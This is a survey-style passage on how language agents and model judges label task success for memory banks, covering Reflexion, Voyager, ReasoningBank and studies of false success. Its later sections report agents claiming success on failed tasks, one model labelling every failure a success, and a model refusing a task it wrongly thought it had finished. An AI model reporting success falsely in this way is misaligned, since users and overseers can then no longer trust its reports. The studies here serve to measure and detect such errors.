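# How language agents judge their own task success, and what goes wrong when they are mistaken

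## How past episodes become an agent's memory

A language agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks by taking actions, such as clicking through websites, running commands, querying databases or playing games. The model receives an instruction and an observation of its surroundings, writes some reasoning and picks an action. Other software executes the action and returns a new observation. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the instruction until the agent stops. A trajectory is the record of an episode. For web agents, *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) defines a trajectory as the sequence of observations, each with the reasoning and action that followed it, up to a final observation.

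The model's weights do not change between episodes, so an agent retains nothing from earlier tasks unless its designers add a form of memory. Many add a memory bank, a store outside the model from which the agent retrieves material for new tasks. Memory banks are attractive because they let the agent adapt without frequent retraining, according to the survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025). In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave a memory bank to an agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and ran it on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites. The agent's success rate rose from 40.5% to 48.8%, and its average episode fell from 9.7 steps to 8.3.

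To learn from past episodes, an agent needs some indication of which ones worked. A success label provides this by attaching a yes, a no or a score to each episode. Ground truth is whether the agent actually achieved the task, as far as the best available check can establish. A label can come from an external verifier, which uses evidence beyond a model's opinion, such as a test run, the state of a database or a person's inspection. It can also come from a model judge, a language model that reads the trajectory and gives a verdict. When the agent's own model judges the episode without outside evidence, the label is a self-judgment.

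### One episode through the loop

Suppose a shopper tells a web agent to send her latest order to her office instead of her home. The agent finds the order in her order history but sees no button for editing it, so it goes to the account's address book and replaces the home address with the office address. The shop's website confirms that the change is saved. The agent then stops and reports that the order will go to the office.

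The episode failed because the shop's address book applies only to future orders, so the order in question still has the home address.

Next the episode gets a label. A benchmark designer could write a program that catches the mistake by looking up the order in the shop's database. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) points out that in real use such a check is usually missing when the agent writes to memory, and a language model grades the episode instead. The judge in ReasoningBank works from the instruction and the trajectory, with no reference answer. In the shopper's case, it would find a saved address, a confirmation from the shop and a confident closing message. If it labels the episode a success, the result is a false success, which is a failed episode with a success label.

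ReasoningBank then uses a model to distil the trajectory into a few short items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a body of advice. It does not keep the raw trajectory, which is long and full of detail that matters only to that task. The model extracts strategies to follow if the episode was labelled a success, and pitfalls to avoid if it was labelled a failure. The mislabelled episode therefore yields the strategy of editing the address book to redirect an order, and the system adds this item to the bank.

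A week later, the same shopper wants a lamp sent to her sister. The system converts the new instruction into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then finds the stored episodes with the closest embeddings and adds their lessons to the agent's instructions. The advice about the address book is an excellent match even though it is false, because matching depends only on similarity of meaning. The agent reads the advice and goes straight to the address book.

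Other agents select memories by stored score, age or a mixture of criteria. Asadolahi and colleagues cover all these cases by writing a stored episode as a triple of task, response and score. They observe that once the score influences which episodes the agent retrieves, trusts or copies, it steers future behaviour much as a reward does in reinforcement learning, although no weights change. The resulting episode is also scored and stored, so errors can compound.

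### Three kinds of memory

Agents differ in how much of an episode they keep. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* sorts memory designs by how closely they follow the raw record. Cases stay close to it, strategies draw general advice from it, and skills turn it into something the agent can execute. Another survey, *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), notes that what an agent keeps as cases and strategies depends mostly on whether it succeeded or failed. The effect of misjudging an episode's success varies with the memory design.

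A reflection is a type of strategy in which the agent writes a lesson about why an episode went as it did. In the simplest use, the agent works on one task repeatedly, and the success or failure label decides whether it stops or tries again, as in *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023). If a failed attempt is labelled a success, the agent hands over the failed result without writing a reflection or trying again. If a successful attempt is labelled a failure, the agent looks for the cause of a failure that never happened, and whatever explanation it writes goes into memory. Reflections are short and can apply to tasks that look quite different, but they leave out most of the evidence, so a later reader has little to check the lesson against.

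An agent can store trajectories from past episodes and retrieve them, whole or abbreviated, as worked examples. This preserves the link between situation and outcome, but the long texts fill the model's limited input. Some systems keep only the trajectories labeled as successes and discard the rest. Others keep both successes and failures, and the agent uses the labels to determine which examples to imitate and which to avoid.

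Failed episodes are worth keeping only if the system can use them. On WebArena's shopping tasks, Ouyang and colleagues compared memories built from successful trajectories alone with memories built from both successes and failures. Adding failures raised the success rate of ReasoningBank, which extracts warnings from them, from 46.5% to 49.7%. The rate for Synapse, which retrieves past trajectories as examples, rose only slightly, from 40.6% to 41.7%. The rate for Agent Workflow Memory, which extracts reusable routines from successful episodes, fell from 44.4% to 42.2%.

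A skill library holds reusable procedures, often program code. The label acts as an admission test, as in Voyager, a Minecraft-playing agent by Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, which adds a program to its library once a check accepts the result. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of such skills, define a skill by four components:

- a condition for when it applies
- a policy that chooses the actions
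- a condition for when to stop
- an interface through which the agent or another skill can call it

The interface makes skills powerful because complex ones can build on simple ones, but it also lets a faulty program admitted because of a wrong label become part of other programs. In a benchmark reported by Jiang and colleagues, curated skills raised agents' pass rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills the agents wrote themselves lowered them by 1.3. Wrong labels explain at most part of this result, because a skill can also fail by being too specific to the task it came from.

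### Counting right and wrong labels

An episode either succeeded or failed, and its label is either success or failure. That gives four outcomes.

| | Labelled a success | Labelled a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Episode succeeded | correct success | missed success |
| Episode failed | false success | correct failure |

The judge's sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of successful episodes that it labels as successes. Its leniency is the share of failed episodes that it labels as successes. An ideal judge has a sensitivity of 1 and a leniency of 0. A judge that approves everything has 1 for both, so assessing a judge requires both rates.

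Precision is the share of episodes labelled as successes that did succeed. It is the most important measure for a memory bank that stores episodes labelled as successes, because it gives the fraction of the bank that is worth imitating. Lù and colleagues chose precision as their main measure of judges because developers who train models on approved trajectories want to keep failed ones out of the training data.

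Precision follows from the two rates and one further quantity, the agent's true success rate. Call that rate a, the judge's sensitivity s and its leniency l. Of all episodes, a fraction a succeed, and the judge approves a share s of them, which contributes s·a to the approved pile. A fraction 1 − a fail, and the judge approves a share l of those, which contributes l·(1 − a). Hence

precision = s·a / (s·a + l·(1 − a))

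Asadolahi and colleagues use the complement of this expression, the wrong share of newly trusted memories, in their model of how a bank evolves.

The result depends strongly on *a*. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a leniency of 0.30, and three agents of different ability each attempt 100 tasks.

| Tasks the agent solves | Real successes stored | False successes stored | Precision | Labels that are correct |
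|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 63 | 9 | 88% | 84% |
| 40 | 36 | 18 | 67% | 78% |
| 10 | 9 | 27 | 25% | 72% |

The judge is the same in every row. Its precision, the share of entries in the memory bank that are real successes, drops from 67% for the agent that solves 40 tasks to 25% for the agent that solves 10. Three out of four entries in the weaker agent's bank are therefore false successes. The judge's accuracy, the share of all its labels that are correct, drops only from 78% to 72%, because accuracy also counts the many failures that the judge correctly rejects, which never enter the bank.

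The formula can also be written in terms of odds. The odds that an approved episode is a real success equal the agent's odds of success, a/(1 − a), multiplied by the ratio of sensitivity to leniency, s/l. With these numbers the ratio is 3, so approval triples the odds, whatever they were before. For an agent that solves 10 tasks in 100, the odds rise from 1:9 to 1:3. If sensitivity and leniency were equal, the ratio would be 1 and the label would carry no information.

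On hard tasks, then, nearly all the possible improvement in precision comes from lowering leniency. For the agent that solves 10 tasks, raising sensitivity to 1.00 increases precision only from 25% to 27%. Reaching 90% precision at the original sensitivity would require lowering leniency from 0.30 to about 0.01.

Among rejected episodes, by contrast, the share that are mislabeled rises as the agent solves more tasks. With the agent that solves 10 tasks, the judge rejects 64 episodes and only one of them is a success, so almost all warnings drawn from them at least concern real failures. With the agent that solves 70, 7 of the 28 rejected episodes are successes. The judge's labels are therefore more reliable for learning from failures when tasks are hard and for learning from successes when tasks are easy.

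The arithmetic assumes that s and l stay fixed as tasks get harder, but for real judges they may change. Measured precision does seem to fall on harder tasks, as the formula predicts. Lù and colleagues tested a judge built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on two sets of office-software tasks. Its precision was 94.6% on the basic set and 63.0% on a more complex set that required planning across several sub-tasks. Part of that drop may come from a change in the judge's leniency rather than from the agents' lower success rate.

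### Where researchers can check the answer

Measuring leniency or precision takes tasks whose outcomes someone can verify. Five collections of such tasks recur in this research.

- ALFWorld, which Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *ALFWorld*, introduced, consists of household tasks in text form, such as putting a washed apple in the fridge. It has six task types and a test set of 134 tasks in unfamiliar rooms.
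- WebArena, by Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, has 812 tasks on working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a store-management system, among others. Programs check the agent's answer or the resulting state of the site, for instance whether an order exists.
- HumanEval, from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, contains 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. A unit test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one.
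- MBPP, from Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, contains 974 short Python problems for entry-level programmers, each with three test cases.
- BIRD, from *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (2023), pairs 12,751 questions with queries in the database language SQL, over 95 databases. An answer counts as correct if the agent's query returns exactly the same result as the reference query, as *Companion Agents* (2026) describes the official scoring.

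These checks can also be wrong, and their errors are best documented for WebArena. Some of its answer checks use a language model to decide whether two phrasings mean the same thing. *WebChoreArena* (2025) found annotation errors or evaluation problems in about 134 of 229 reviewed tasks. Lù and colleagues found that, across five web benchmarks including WebArena, the official rules accepted only 55.9% of the episodes that human experts judged successful.

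Researchers have responded by correcting both verdicts and benchmarks. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) reviewed every failed run and overturned the verdict only when the agent had demonstrably met the requirements and the checker had rejected it over something like answer formatting. The reviewers gave most weight to the state of the website and never let the agent's own account override it. Other work, including *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), uses WebArena-Verified, a release with deterministic checks whose tasks and reference answers have been audited.

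If an overly strict checker rejects a run that completed the task and a model judge approves it, the judge is right, but the comparison counts the approval as a false success. Figures based on the original WebArena checks can therefore overstate how lenient judges are.

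## Where existing agents get their success labels

Agents that learn from past episodes differ in who or what assigns the success label, what evidence the labeler has, and how the label is then used. Terms such as "self-evaluation" and "self-verification" hide much of this difference, because they refer to a model's opinion of a transcript in some experiments and to a check against the correct answer in others.

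### Reflexion's changing evaluator

Shinn and colleagues built Reflexion from three parts. A language model called the actor attempts the task. An evaluator scores the finished trajectory, usually just as a success or failure. After a failure, a self-reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier reflections, and writes a short diagnosis with advice. The system stores this text and resets the task, and the actor tries again with the advice in its input. The cycle continues until the evaluator accepts an attempt or the allowed attempts run out. The system keeps only the latest one to three reflections so that they fit into the model's input.

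In one of their ALFWorld examples, the agent must examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picks up a mug at desk 1, where the observation also lists a lamp, then walks to desk 2 and tries twice to switch on a lamp that is not there. The attempt fails. In its reflection, the agent writes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp is on desk 1. On the second attempt, it goes to desk 1, picks up the mug, turns on the lamp and succeeds. The failure label was correct and the reflection probably helped, but only by recording where the lamp was. The advice about the order did not contribute, since the agent took the mug first again.

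The evaluator changes from one benchmark to the next. HotpotQA is a set of 113,000 questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. Each question has a reference answer, and the evaluator reports a success only if the agent's answer matches it exactly. The success label therefore depends on the reference answer, even though the agent never reads it. Shinn and colleagues describe the agent as correcting its mistakes without access to the true answer, but it retries only the questions labeled wrong, so it never risks replacing a correct answer with a wrong one. Critics of self-correction research later singled out this dependence on the reference answer.

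The agent ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and was given the relevant article text. Its accuracy on 100 questions rose from 68% to 80% after it reflected on its wrong answers and retried them. The reflections account for some of the gain, because agents that retried without them solved none of the questions they had first missed. But the experiment does not show whether the agent could have identified on its own which answers to retry.

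On ALFWorld, the simulator signals when a task is complete but not when an attempt has gone wrong, so Shinn and colleagues needed a way to decide when the agent should give up and reflect. One version asked a language model to classify the attempt. The other used a simple rule, under which the agent reflects if it has repeated an action and got the same response for more than three cycles, or has taken more than 30 actions. With the rule, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 consecutive trials. The comparison agent used ReAct, a method in which a model alternates written reasoning with actions, and it stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials. The rule detects only that the agent is stuck or slow. The simulator determines success, so false successes are unlikely in this version.

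For programming tasks, Reflexion evaluates each program by running tests that the model wrote. The model writes each test with a description, a parser discards tests that are not valid code, and the system keeps at most six. If the program passes them all, the agent submits it. Otherwise the agent reflects and revises. A real interpreter runs the tests, but the model chose the expected outputs, so the same misreading of the problem can end up in both the program and its tests. Reflexion raised the share of HumanEval problems solved from 80% to 91%. On MBPP, where wrong programs passed the agent's own tests much more often, the share fell from 80% to 77%.

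Shinn and colleagues also tested Reflexion with parts removed, using 50 hard HumanEval problems translated into Rust. The base model solved 60% and full Reflexion solved 68%, but an agent that reflected without running any tests solved 52%. They attribute this to the agent being unable to tell when its program was already right, so it kept making harmful edits. The gap between 60% and 52% is only four problems, but the explanation fits the design, since a reflection loop without a usable label has no way to detect when to stop.

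Shinn and colleagues list Reflexion's reliance on the model's ability to evaluate itself as one of its disadvantages. Two of their three main results hardly test that ability, because the evaluator had the answer key on HotpotQA and the simulator confirmed each success on ALFWorld.

### Rewards from the environment

Other agents of 2023 took their labels directly from the environment. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gave an agent a set of practice tasks and let it retry failures, as in Reflexion, up to a fixed limit. On HotpotQA, success again meant an exact match with the reference answer. On ALFWorld, it meant completing the task in time. On WebShop, a simulated online store, it meant buying an item that matched every requested attribute.

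ExpeL stores every trajectory in a pool of experiences and uses it according to its success label. After a failure, the agent reflects and tries again, while a successful trajectory becomes an example it can retrieve for similar tasks. When the pool holds both a failed and a successful attempt at the same task, a model compares them and writes general insights about what made the difference. It also looks for good habits shared by successes on different tasks.

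Each new insight starts with an importance count of two. As the model processes more trajectories, it can raise the count by endorsing or editing the insight, or lower it by disagreeing. The system deletes any insight whose count reaches zero. Zhao and colleagues added this safeguard because even a successful trajectory can be clumsy and lead to a misleading insight.

ExpeL solved 59% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 40% for ReAct, and 39% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 28%. It needed no success labels during these tests because it had one attempt per task and added nothing to its memory. Using ground truth only for practice is realistic, since a developer may well have practice tasks with known answers even if no one can check the tasks that come later.

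An agent that has success labels may still write unsound reflections on its episodes. When Zhao and colleagues also used the agent's reflections to generate insights, accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 39% to 29%, barely above ReAct's 28%. They suspect that some reflections contained hallucinations that misled the model.

In REMEMBERER, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Semi-Parametric Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used the environment's reward to label individual actions. Each row of its memory holds a task, an observation, an action and a value Q, which estimates the total reward still to come after taking that action in that situation. After an action that earns reward r, the system forms a new estimate:

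Q′ = r + γ · max Q(next observation, action)

The factor γ discounts later rewards, and the maximum runs over the actions on record for the next observation. The system then blends the new estimate with the stored one:

Q ← (1 − α) · Q + α · Q′, where α = 1/N

N is the number of times the system has updated the value, so the stored value is roughly a running average. A single lucky episode loses influence as more evidence arrives. A yes-or-no label assigned once to an episode is not corrected this way.

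WebShop gives a score between 0 and 1 only after the purchase. With the formula for Q′, that score would take several rounds of updates to reach the early actions of an episode. Zhang and colleagues therefore credited each action with the discounted rewards of the rest of the episode. Without this change, the average reward estimated from the values in memory was 0.62 on WebShop, while the agent was actually earning 0.84. With the change, the estimate was 0.86. A memory can therefore hold inaccurate labels for actions even when the reward is correct. However, the change also gives credit to unnecessary clicks in a successful episode, until other episodes bring their average down.

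When the agent faces a new situation, the system retrieves similar rows and advises it to take actions with high values and avoid those with values of zero or below. After practice on ten tasks, the agent succeeded on 39% of WebShop tasks, compared with 36% for ReAct and 29% for the same model with fixed examples. On WikiHow, a set of 70 navigation tasks in a mobile app, it succeeded on 93%, compared with 90% with fixed examples. Its success rate there fell to 81% when the advice left out the actions to avoid, so the labels that marked bad choices accounted for much of the benefit.

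### Voyager's critic and the state of the game

Voyager is an agent that plays Minecraft, a game with no fixed goal. One GPT-4 call proposes tasks suited to the agent's situation, and another writes a program to carry them out. Wang and colleagues did not want to code a separate success check for every task the model might propose, so they used another GPT-4 call as a critic to judge success.

The critic receives the task, general advice about it and a description of the agent's state after the program has run. The description covers the agent's health, hunger, position, equipment and inventory, nearby blocks and the contents of chests. The critic writes out its reasoning, then returns true or false, and adds a critique if it judges that the task failed. In one example from its instructions, the task is to mine three wood logs and the inventory holds two oak and two spruce logs, which counts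 as a success. In another, the agent has the materials for a wooden pickaxe but has not made one, which counts as a failure.

The critic is the same model as the agent, but it judges facts that the game supplies, so its labels are better grounded than pure self-judgment. An agent's mistaken belief that it made a pickaxe, for example, doesn't add one to the inventory. However, the critic sees the final inventory but not the initial one, so if the agent already had three logs before the task began, a program that mined nothing could pass.

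If the critic approves, the program enters the skill library and the agent starts a new task. For later tasks, the system retrieves the five most relevant skills, and new programs can call them. If the critic rejects the program, its critique goes into the next round of programming, and after four unsuccessful rounds the agent gets a different task. The system also gives the model that proposes new tasks a list of completed and failed ones. A wrong label can therefore add a bad program to the library and mislead the model about which tasks the agent is ready to attempt.

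Voyager discovered 63 different items within 160 rounds of prompting. When Wang and colleagues removed the critic, that number fell by 73%, the largest drop for any of the three kinds of feedback they tested. Some check on attempts before they enter the library evidently matters, but Wang and colleagues did not measure how often the critic was right. Removing it also took away the written critiques, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from wrong programs entering the library. A critic is also not enough by itself. When they gave the same module to a version of Reflexion, which had neither Voyager's task proposals nor its skill library, that agent failed to make even a wooden tool in three runs.

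The only critic error that Wang and colleagues describe is a missed success. The critic sometimes did not recognise string in the inventory as proof that the agent had beaten a spider, which can drop string when it dies. Such an error leads to further attempts and may keep a correct program out of the library, but it does not add a faulty one. For building tasks, where the text-only model could not see the result, Wang and colleagues had people act as critics instead. With their feedback, the agent built a house and a Nether portal, a structure that leads to another part of the game.

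### Judges that read the trajectory

On websites, a model judge usually has no equivalent of Minecraft's inventory. *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) used a judge that Pan and colleagues had developed earlier that year. After each task, the judge reads the instruction and the trajectory and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. A model extracts workflows only from episodes that score 1, and adds them to the agent's instructions for the next task. Workflows are short routines with details such as product names replaced by placeholders.

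Workflows can build on one another. In one run, the agent learned a workflow for finding a place on a map by name, then reused those steps in a longer workflow for getting the place's zip code. With GPT-4, the agent succeeded on 35.5% of WebArena tasks, compared with 23.5% for the best earlier agent that didn't use human-written workflows.

Agent Workflow Memory can also work offline, from annotated examples collected in advance. Wang and colleagues' results on Mind2Web, a benchmark that checks each step of a web task, allow a rough comparison between these trusted examples and episodes that only a model has approved. On tasks similar to the annotated ones, the agent got 45.1% of steps right with workflows from the annotated examples and 43.6% with workflows from its own approved episodes. Wang and colleagues note that the agent's own trajectories are sometimes wrong and can lead to incorrect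 workflows.

On websites from unfamiliar domains the order reversed, and the agent scored 35.5% with workflows from its own episodes and 32.6% with workflows from the annotated examples. Its own episodes came from the sites it was working on, while the annotated examples came from other kinds of sites. In this experiment, the benefit of relevant memories outweighed the harm from wrong labels. The size of that harm is hard to estimate from this result because the two sets of workflows also differed in content.

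Ouyang and colleagues adopted the same kind of judge for ReasoningBank and ran it on the agent's own underlying model, so its labels are self-judgments. The judge receives the user's request, the trajectory, the final state of the webpage and the agent's reply. Its instructions distinguish three kinds of task:

- If the user wants information, the reply must contain it or state that it is unavailable. The judge should also look for missing steps, such as naming the most-searched items in a shop without sorting the list first.
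- If the user wants to reach a certain page, the judge should go by the actions and the final page and ignore the reply.
- If the user wants to change something on the site, the judge should again go by the actions and the final page.

Ignoring the agent's reply prevents a confident closing message from determining the success label. But the final page depends on where the agent chose to stop, whereas Minecraft's inventory is the same wherever the agent looks. The agent that changed the shopper's address book would stop on that page, which shows the new address but not the unchanged order.

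Because web pages are long, Ouyang and colleagues replaced the observations in the trajectory with the agent's written thinking. Apart from the final page, the judge may therefore depend largely on the agent's own account of what it saw.

ReasoningBank adds up to three items from each episode, without merging or deleting any. It learns from judged failures as well as judged successes, so when the judge mistakes a success for a failure, ReasoningBank stores a warning against something that worked, whereas Agent Workflow Memory only loses a useful example.

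*Memento* (2025) describes an agent for research tasks that stores past trajectories, labeled as successes or failures, in a "case bank" and draws on similar cases when deciding what to do.

Ouyang and colleagues tested ReasoningBank with three models on WebArena, leaving out its map tasks. They also ran Agent Workflow Memory with the same methods of retrieving and adding memories. The success rates were:

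| Model | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank | ReasoningBank with five attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 44.1% | 48.8% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.6% | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 40.8% | 46.3% | 48.8% |

WebArena's own checks produced these scores, but the agents never saw them. ReasoningBank therefore improved all three models using only labels from a model judge. Agent Workflow Memory also relied on a model judge here but helped much less, and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet it scored slightly below the agent without memory. The benefit evidently depends a great deal on what a system extracts from a labelled episode. Part of ReasoningBank's advantage comes from its use of failures.

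ReasoningBank also raised the success rate on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues in which a fix must pass the project's tests. The rate rose from 34.2% to 38.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 54.0% to 57.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In the variant shown in the table's last column, the agent attempts each task five times. A model then compares all five attempts and extracts lessons from their differences. The model is told that some attempts may have succeeded and others failed, and it has to find the patterns that consistently led to success. Five attempts give it more evidence than one would, but it still has no outside check.

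By default, ReasoningBank retrieves lessons from only one past episode for each new task. This worked best on the shopping tasks, where the success rate fell steadily from 49.7% with one episode to 44.4% with four. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that additional episodes introduce conflicts and noise. But if the single retrieved episode has a wrong label, the agent sees no other episode that might contradict it.

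Model judges are appealing partly because they add little computation. In ReasoningBank, judging used about 2,200 of the roughly 53,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) per task, or about 4%. A model judge can also assess any task that leaves a readable record. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can err, especially when tasks are ambiguous, and they measured its accuracy at 72.7% on the shopping tasks. They suggest stronger verifiers, human feedback or voting among several judges as possible improvements.

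### Outcomes inferred from the agent's own remarks

The IBM Research system described in *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (Fang, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) uses labels of very different quality. It uses ground-truth labels when a benchmark or other evaluation provides them. Otherwise, it infers whether the agent succeeded, failed or recovered from passages in the agent's written reasoning where it reconsiders its approach, notices an error or corrects itself.

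This method can detect failures that the agent noticed, but it is weakest when the agent noticed nothing wrong, because its reasoning then contains no such remarks. The agent that changed the address book never expressed doubt, so its reasoning would resemble that of an agent that had done the job properly.

The system goes beyond a simple yes or no, and the type of outcome determines what it stores:

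- A clean success yields a strategy tip, such as checking that a payment method exists before starting a checkout.
- A successful but wasteful episode yields an optimisation tip, such as emptying a shopping cart with one command instead of removing items one at a time.
- An error that the agent overcame yields a recovery tip, which records both the problem and the solution.

For failures and inefficiencies, a model also traces back through the agent's reasoning to find the decision responsible.

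The system also uses labels when it cleans up its memory. It groups tips about similar subtasks, merges duplicates and resolves contradictions, preferring tips from successful episodes to tips from failed ones. A tip from an episode wrongly labeled a success could therefore displace a correct lesson from a real failure. However, each tip keeps a link to the episodes behind it, so a developer who discovers a wrong label can find the tips that came from that episode.

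Fang and colleagues tested the system on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents complete everyday tasks through the programming interfaces of apps such as Spotify and Venmo. They measured scenario goal completion, which requires an agent to solve every variant of a task. On new tasks, the tips raised this rate by up to 14.3 percentage points. The gain on the complex tasks was 28.5 points.

The systems compare as follows:

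| System | Who or what issues the label | Evidence | What the label triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion, HotpotQA | Exact-match check | Reference answer | Stop, or reflect and retry |
| Reflexion, ALFWorld | Simulator for success; rule or model for giving up | Task state; the agent's behaviour | Stop, or reflect and retry |
| Reflexion, programming | Tests written by the model | Results of running the program | Submit, or reflect and retry |
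| ExpeL | Environment | Reference answer or task state | Retries, stored examples and insights |
| REMEMBERER | Environment | Reward | Encouraged and discouraged actions |
| Voyager | Separate GPT-4 call | Game state after the program runs | Entry to skill library, or critique and retry |
| Agent Workflow Memory, online | Model judge | Instruction and trajectory | Workflows from judged successes only |
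| ReasoningBank | Agent's own model | Request, trajectory, final page and reply | Strategies or warnings |
| Fang and colleagues' system | Evaluation if available; otherwise a model's inference | Evaluation report, or the agent's written reasoning | Type of tip, and priority when tips conflict |

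## How often agents and model judges pass failed episodes

### The agent's own report

The easiest success label to obtain is the agent's own closing report. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measures how often these reports are false on tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. A language model plays a customer who wants, for example, a refund. The agent talks to the customer and changes records in a database, and a program then checks whether the records are correct. Advani collected 9,876 trajectories from eight families of models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the agent failed in 1,730 of them.

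Advani sorted these failures by the agent's last message, using text patterns that matched a human reader's labels on 91.5% of 200 sampled cases. An episode counted as a false success if the agent claimed the job was done, for instance that a refund had gone through, and as an honest failure if the agent admitted it could not do the job or passed the customer on to a person. Of the failures, 36% were false successes, 44% were honest and the rest were ambiguous. A memory bank labeled from these closing messages would have a leniency of at least 36%.

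The share of failed episodes that a model passed ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which is trained to reason at length before it acts. The extra reasoning did not help because the model used it to explain why the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

The share of failures that were false successes also varied by type of task. It was 45% for the airline and 48% for the shop, but only 3% for the telecoms company, where the simulated customer can also check the state of the system. This check may well prevent false claims, but the telecoms tasks differ in other ways too, and Advani had no second set of tasks where the customer could check the system to compare.

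Advani repeated the measurement on AppWorld, where an agent ends a task by writing a status of success or failure to a database, so nobody has to interpret the agent's wording. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, so Advani counted only the two that sometimes reported failure. Those two wrote a status in 1,879 failed episodes, and in 1,425 of them (76%) the status was "success". The models behind these agents, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, date from 2024 or earlier, so the figure describes an older generation.

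On AppWorld, agents falsely claimed success in 88% of their failures at the lowest of three difficulty levels, 76% at the middle one and 70% at the highest. This may be because agents that made false claims on the easiest tasks seem to have looked around only briefly before stopping. They had made 23 calls to the apps on average, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure. On the hardest tasks the order reversed, with 51 calls before a false claim and 34 before admitting failure. False claims accounted for 95% of failures on Spotify tasks, which mostly involve reading data, and 65% on Amazon tasks, where the agent has to place an order or make a payment and a failure is harder to overlook. These percentages are shares of failures, and agents fail more often on hard tasks, so hard tasks may still produce more false successes in total.

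Advani then tested ways to detect the false successes on tau2-bench. He trained simple classifiers on the words and phrases in the trajectories and compared them with five language models acting as judges. He measured AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On tasks absent from its training data, a classifier scored 0.83, while no judge exceeded 0.65 under any of the prompts. A person who reviewed the 10% of episodes that the classifier ranked most suspicious would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge's ranking.

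The comparison favours the classifier because it was trained on labelled examples, while the judges had none. Half of the episodes it flagged at that rate were real successes, so its flags can help direct human attention but can't serve as labels. When the classifier was trained on airline tasks and tested on shop tasks, or the reverse, it scored only about 0.7, but adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain brought the score back to 0.83.

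On AppWorld, the classifier scored 0.95 and the best judge 0.54, but these scores are weak evidence of how well either one judges success. The test contained only failed episodes, and the methods had to separate false claims of success from honest reports of failure. A perfect judge of task success would score 0.5, because it would mark every episode as a failure. The classifier had learned to predict when an agent would misreport a failure, which is useful but is a different task from judging success.

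### Self-graded memories

Asadolahi and colleagues measured how leniently models grade their own answers when building memory banks from factual questions. A model answered each question and then graded its answer without seeing the reference answer, and the grade went into the bank. Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed 31% of its wrong answers (95% confidence interval 26% to 35%), GPT-5.4 endorsed 41% (36% to 47%), and GPT-5.4-mini endorsed 54% (49% to 58%).

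These figures show that models from two companies, including one large model, are highly lenient when they grade their own answers, but they do not rank the models. Asadolahi and colleagues point out that they did not use the same procedure in every bank to establish which answers were wrong. Each model also graded its own mistakes, so the set of mistakes differed between models. A model that answers the easy questions correctly is left with errors that may be harder to spot, so it could appear more lenient than a weaker model without being a worse grader.

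*From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues, 2026) shows such labels entering an agent's memory. A language model controls a simulated household robot with wheels and one arm through commands such as moving, grabbing and placing. When the agent ends a task, it writes a report of what it did and whether it believes it succeeded. Nobody checks that belief before the report goes into a memory that the agent can search before later tasks.

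The robot's two tasks were to put a mug, a box and a cube into a cupboard, and then to swap the mug and the cube, which requires a temporary place for one of them. The simulator checked whether the objects ended up in the right positions. On the swap, GPT-4.1 succeeded in 44% of attempts, Qwen3 Coder in 66%, DeepSeek V3.1 in 76% and Claude 4 Sonnet in all 16 of its attempts. DeepSeek V3.1 failed about 75 of 306 attempts and labelled every failure a success, so its leniency was 100% and its labels could not be used to tell failures from successes. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 Coder also reported successes that had not happened. Claude 4 Sonnet never failed, so the experiment could not test whether it would have identified a failure.

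After finishing the cupboard task, a model sometimes refused to start the swap because it wrongly concluded that it had already done it.

Shaji and colleagues compared success rates with zero to three past episodes in memory. As memory grew, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3.1 improved slightly, while Qwen3 Coder improved slightly on the cupboard task and got slightly worse on the swap. The stored episodes were highly relevant because the objects and the robot started in the same positions every time. Shaji and colleagues suspect that wrongly labelled memories limited the benefit, but they did not test this by correcting the labels. Memory did reduce the number of commands the agents used, so they were reusing something from past episodes even where their success rate did not rise.

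### What model judges see and miss

Separate judge models also pass many failed episodes. To test judges of web agents, Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 trajectories from agents built on four models and asked six experts to decide whether each had succeeded. They then had 12 judges assess the same trajectories. Every judge had an overall precision below 70%, meaning that more than 30% of the episodes each one passed were failures. The table shows a selection of the results.

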